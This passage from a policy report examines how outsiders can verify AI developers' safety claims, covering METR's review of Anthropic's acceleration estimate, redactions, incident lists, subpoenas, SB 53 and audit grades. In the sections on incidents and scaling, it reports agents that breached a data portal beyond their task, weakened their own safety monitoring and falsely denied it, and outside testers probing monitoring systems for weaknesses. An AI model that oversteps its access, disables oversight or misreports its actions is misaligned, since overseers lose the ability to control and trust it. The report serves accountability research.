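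Even then, a supplier could use the cheap model to make the decision and run the approved one later just to produce the proof. If the two outputs differ, the proof won't match the decision on file. If they agree, the switch didn't change that decision, although the office may have paid for a better model than it got.

None of these methods can show what staff do with an output. A caseworker may see the score only after she has decided, or may treat a score that is "guidance" as an order. The proof would be the same either way, and a reviewer could tell the difference only from the case files and override records.

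## Which methods could work for claims about AI safety

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make claims about their own conduct as well as their products. They typically claim that they have tested their models for dangerous abilities, that their safeguards prevent misuse, that they report incidents, and that staff oversee the company's internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. Outsiders can test released models, but they can't use unreleased ones or watch the staff at work.

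| Claim | What an outsider can check now | What needs the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested for dangerous abilities | Whether a released model has a given ability | Results for unreleased models, and how hard staff tried to bring the ability out |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | Whether particular harmful requests get through | How much of the company's real traffic the safeguards cover |
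| The company reports incidents | Whether an incident known from elsewhere is on its list | How many incidents are missing |
| Staff oversee AI agents | Almost nothing | Logs, and tests of the monitoring system |

A company can miss a gap in its own safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then revised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. An outside tester would have found the gap only by sending the kind of request that the classifier missed.

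Whether outsiders can check a claim also depends on its wording. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged developers to make "verifiable claims", statements specific enough to be wrong, for which others can gather evidence. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. They proposed outside audits, shared incident reports, software that keeps an audit trail, and hardware such as secure chips. They also wanted developers to measure precisely how much computing power a project uses.

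Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. She works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but wrote the essay in her own name. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence about the risks, since there is little worth verifying yet. She seems right about most safety claims, but Anthropic made one in August 2026 that was precise enough for METR to dispute.

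### How METR checked a claim by Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in its August risk report that its model Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If AI helps build better AI, the company's models could improve faster than its ability to understand and control them.

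Twofold acceleration is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is plausibly the cause.

METR had already found problems with Anthropic's February report in the same series. In it, Anthropic concluded, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Checking only whether the conclusion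 was right would have missed that the report did not support it.

For the August report, METR got much better access. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and read a private version of the risk report. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

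The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Including internal models matters because a company may use a model for months without releasing it.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
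| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The published figures alone don't establish a doubling, since 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index also measures only well-specified tasks, which a program can grade, so progress on messier work could be slower.

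Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, 80% of a doubling would mean that AI alone had raised the rate of progress to 1.8 times its earlier level. Whether that crosses a threshold of two depends on how Anthropic counts the remaining 20%. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy.

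Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated what a doubling would imply. Suppose growing computing power used to supply 40% of progress and better software 60%. To double the total without faster growth in computing power, software would have to supply 160% of the old total, or 2.7 times as much as before. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to become about seven times (2.7²) as productive. Cotra's own range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. That is close to Cotra's figure, but staff estimates are weak evidence, as METR had pointed out in May, and different assumptions would give a different figure.

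### What the private version contained

METR compared the public and private versions of the August report. The public version stated that AI made research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

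Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Similarly, the British welfare department's annual report gave the reassuring conclusion of its fairness analysis but left out the disparities. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

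In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work changed the company's mind.

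### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This right was valuable because readers might otherwise have mistaken the benchmark index for the whole case.

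METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other key measures, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research down. Readers therefore have to trust several things:

- The hidden evidence really supports a doubling. METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed on some points.
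- AI is the main cause. METR's reasons for believing this are among the redactions, although it could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- Anthropic's data were accurate and complete. METR chose its own methods, but the company kept the records.
- The redactions protect real secrets. A reader can't tell a trade secret from an awkward fact when both are missing.

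Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since listed this allocation among three measurements that the public should have, and the company plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Until they do, the split is a self-reported number. Brundage and colleagues wanted precise measurement for this kind of claim in 2020.

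METR may deserve more trust than a hired reviewer because it took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of Anthropic's models, and it contradicted the company on a point that mattered to investors. But it needs companies to invite it back, and it acknowledged that it could lose access by criticising redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

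### Incidents that companies report about themselves

An outsider who wants to know whether AI agents misbehave inside a company relies mostly on what the company publishes. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The law generally doesn't require companies to publish such cases, and embarrassing admissions are better evidence than assurances. But the number of published cases doesn't show how often the agents misbehave.

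Suppose the agents of two companies each misbehave 100 times in a year. The first company detects 20 cases and publishes all of them, while the second detects 80 and publishes 40. The second company's agents look worse because its list is twice as long. An outsider who sees only the lists can't tell that the agents misbehaved equally often, that the second company monitors them better, or that the first is more honest about what it finds.

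Delay is another weakness. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody told the government until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government could not take the breach into account in its decisions, and readers of OpenAI's list could not tell that anything was missing.

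The Medicare case also suggests a check that doesn't depend on the developer. When an agent enters somebody else's system, that system may keep its own access logs. A regulator could ask the operators of hospitals, banks and public portals for records of suspicious traffic from AI companies, then check whether the developer's list includes each incident, just as a checker compares a register with procurement notices. The method fails when an incident stays inside the company or the victim keeps poor logs.

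Incidents inside a company reach the list only if the company's monitoring works, and outsiders have begun to test such monitoring. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR says they found several new ones. It had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this.

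These weaknesses matter more if agents can exploit them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. A company that relies partly on its agents' accounts of their own behavior could miss such a case even if it hid nothing.

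Companies sometimes volunteer worse news than anyone could have forced them to disclose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming mistakes that it did not have to reveal. His praise is conditional on the company not silently omitting the worst, which readers of the report can't check.

### What the law can force out

Regulators can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other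 AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

An FTC subpoena can help verify a safety claim because the reasonable-basis rule requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise. The rule would apply to a developer that advertised filters against dangerous requests, just as it applied to Workado's claim of 98% accuracy. But a subpoena isn't evidence that a company has lied, and the FTC can act only on claims that could mislead consumers, while many safety claims are made to governments and researchers.

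In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could see the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would address the objection about competitors better than publication would, provided that legislators' offices can keep the information confidential.

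California has gone further by regulating some safety statements directly. Its Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can still get the evidence if a claim later comes into doubt.

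The law has gaps that limit its use to a checker. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A sentence such as "not yet by a factor of 2" would be very hard to challenge if the company's central estimate was slightly below two. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not include an agent that breaks into a data portal and does little damage. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only anonymised summaries.

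SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Insiders can reveal things that no outsider would think to ask about. For example, contractors knew long before prosecutors did that people were completing the purchases Nate called automatic. But regulators can't choose when a whistleblower comes forward, and an honest employee may still know only about one team's work.

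### Scores for voluntary promises

Before there were such laws, developers made voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments, starting in 2023. They turned each commitment into a list of specific actions and looked for public evidence of each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

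A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company leaves its weights unprotected. Firms also have good reasons to publish little about security. The scores are best read as a measure of disclosure, like the scores for vendors' FactSheets. The scoring is easy to repeat, and a low score can embarrass a company into publishing something, but a company can also raise its score by writing well about its safety work.

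Whether a company is found to have kept a promise depends heavily on how researchers turn the promise into a test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites a White House accord under which several companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could satisfy that wording with a single contract. A stricter scorer would ask what the evaluator requested, how many requests the company refused, what it redacted, and whether it changed anything afterwards.

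### The methods compared

The table applies the methods from earlier in the report to claims about AI safety. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and no study has measured all seven methods in the same way.

| Method | Cost per claim | Cooperation needed | Ease of gaming | Safety claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and published frameworks | A few hours for the writer, minutes for the reader | Full, since the company writes the text | Easy | Which tests and rules the company says it has |
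| Document requests | Hours to years | From a public body, which may refuse | Moderate, through vague files and redactions | What developers told governments, but seldom their internal papers |
| Outside tests | From under a dollar to weeks of expert work | None for released models | Moderate, if the company recognises the tester | Abilities and safeguards of released models |
| Inspections | Weeks to half a year of one expert's work | Very high, unless a law compels it | Harder if the inspector chooses the evidence | All four kinds, including claims about unreleased models |
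| Attestation and proofs | Cents per answer after an expensive set-up | High | Hard within what it measures | Which model ran, and which result it got on a fixed test |
| Whistleblowing | Little for the public, perhaps a career for the employee | None from the company | Hard for the company, though a source can be wrong | Hidden incidents and ignored rules |
| Legal penalties | Years of work by lawyers | None once a court or regulator compels it | Moderate, through careful wording | Specific statements of fact |

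Inspections can check the most claims, but they need the most cooperation. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work for two closely related claims, compared with a few hours for a register record. The quick methods rely on either what the company chooses to write or what anyone can already test. None of the quick methods in the table can check claims about an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

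### Audits in grades

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much they can establish. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from a time-limited audit of a company's systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The level shows how much the auditor had to trust the company, which the word "audited" alone doesn't.

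METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's claims differed greatly in how much the reviewers could inspect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section of the August report, on models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The assessment of AI-driven acceleration involved eleven weeks of access to internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. A reader who judged the two reviews only by their redactions would trust the weaker one more. In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, which should allow a deeper inspection than either review.

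Applying one method to several companies lets readers compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR reported that the companies had redacted almost nothing else of importance to its conclusions. All four companies took part voluntarily, however, and a fifth could have declined.

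Developers' most serious objection to deep access is security. An evaluator who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a page it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The sensible response is to keep the data on the developer's premises and equipment. This protects the secrets but also lets the developer watch what the evaluator looks at, so an inspector who wants to surprise the company needs to be able to read some records without the company seeing.

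Evaluators' independence is hard to ensure because so few organisations can do the work. One of Anthropic's criteria is that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates. This rules out an obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can still choose a friendlier evaluator the next year. Auditors of company accounts have the same problem. A regulator could reduce it by assigning evaluators and guaranteeing them access for several years, so that they wouldn't lose work by writing a critical report.

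Expertise may be harder to find than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to pay many evaluators, though the money also has to cover its other research. But nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' models may score well on alignment partly because they have learned to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore argues that evaluators should publish their evidence, so that outside scientists can form their own views and identify a careless or overly friendly evaluator. The redactions at Anthropic prevented outside scientists from judging the most important evidence for themselves.

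### Which methods scale

Outside tests of released models scale well because they need no permission and many people can run them at once. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can be broken, and others can repeat it to confirm the result. An evaluator can also run an inexpensive identity test to check that the model it tested is the one the public is getting. Governments could expand this work now, mainly by funding it and protecting testers who report what they find.

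Checking claims about the oversight of agents requires inside access, but not always an eleven-week assessment. The exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks and found faults that the company could reproduce and repair. It resembles a seeded-error test. An evaluator could stage 50 kinds of forbidden behaviour in a safe copy of the system and report how many the monitoring caught. Every reader would interpret that number the same way, and the company could keep the details of the weaknesses secret until it had fixed them. The evaluator would have to write new cases each time, because companies would start training their monitoring on the known ones.

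Full assessments of large questions, such as how much AI accelerates research, take too much work to repeat for every claim. If four developers each made ten important claims a year, and each claim took as long to check as METR's assessment, the work would occupy about 21 people full time. Companies of this size could afford that, but it would require a large share of the few people who can do the work. Some claims would also be out of date before the inspectors had finished.

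Random selection can stretch such a team further. Suppose a risk report contains 40 specific claims, four of which are misleading, and an evaluator examines five that it draws by lot after publication. The chance of finding at least one of the four is

1 − (35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37)

or about 43%. With ten claims it rises to 70%. A company that faces a penalty for false statements has to consider those odds every time it publishes, even though nobody checks most of its claims. This works only if the company can't refuse access once it knows which claims the evaluator has drawn. The voluntary arrangements so far don't guarantee that, since Anthropic could decline requests and dropped the check on computing power halfway through.

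Attestation scales in another sense, because a machine can check millions of signatures. But it can't show that a safety test was good or that an incident list is complete. Registers are even easier to scale, though they prove even less. A published framework backed by a legal duty at least gives an investigator a fixed text to compare with what the company did.

Redacted evidence remains the hardest problem, because secrecy is sometimes justified. Anthropic could help by giving a second team the same data and questions, without METR's answers, and letting both teams publish their estimates. If the second team also found about twofold acceleration, readers would no longer depend on one group's judgement, and competitors would learn nothing new. If it found 1.2-fold, readers would know that the hidden evidence was less clear than METR believed. Both teams would still rely on the company's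 records, so somebody would also have to compare a sample of those records with the machines and people they describe.
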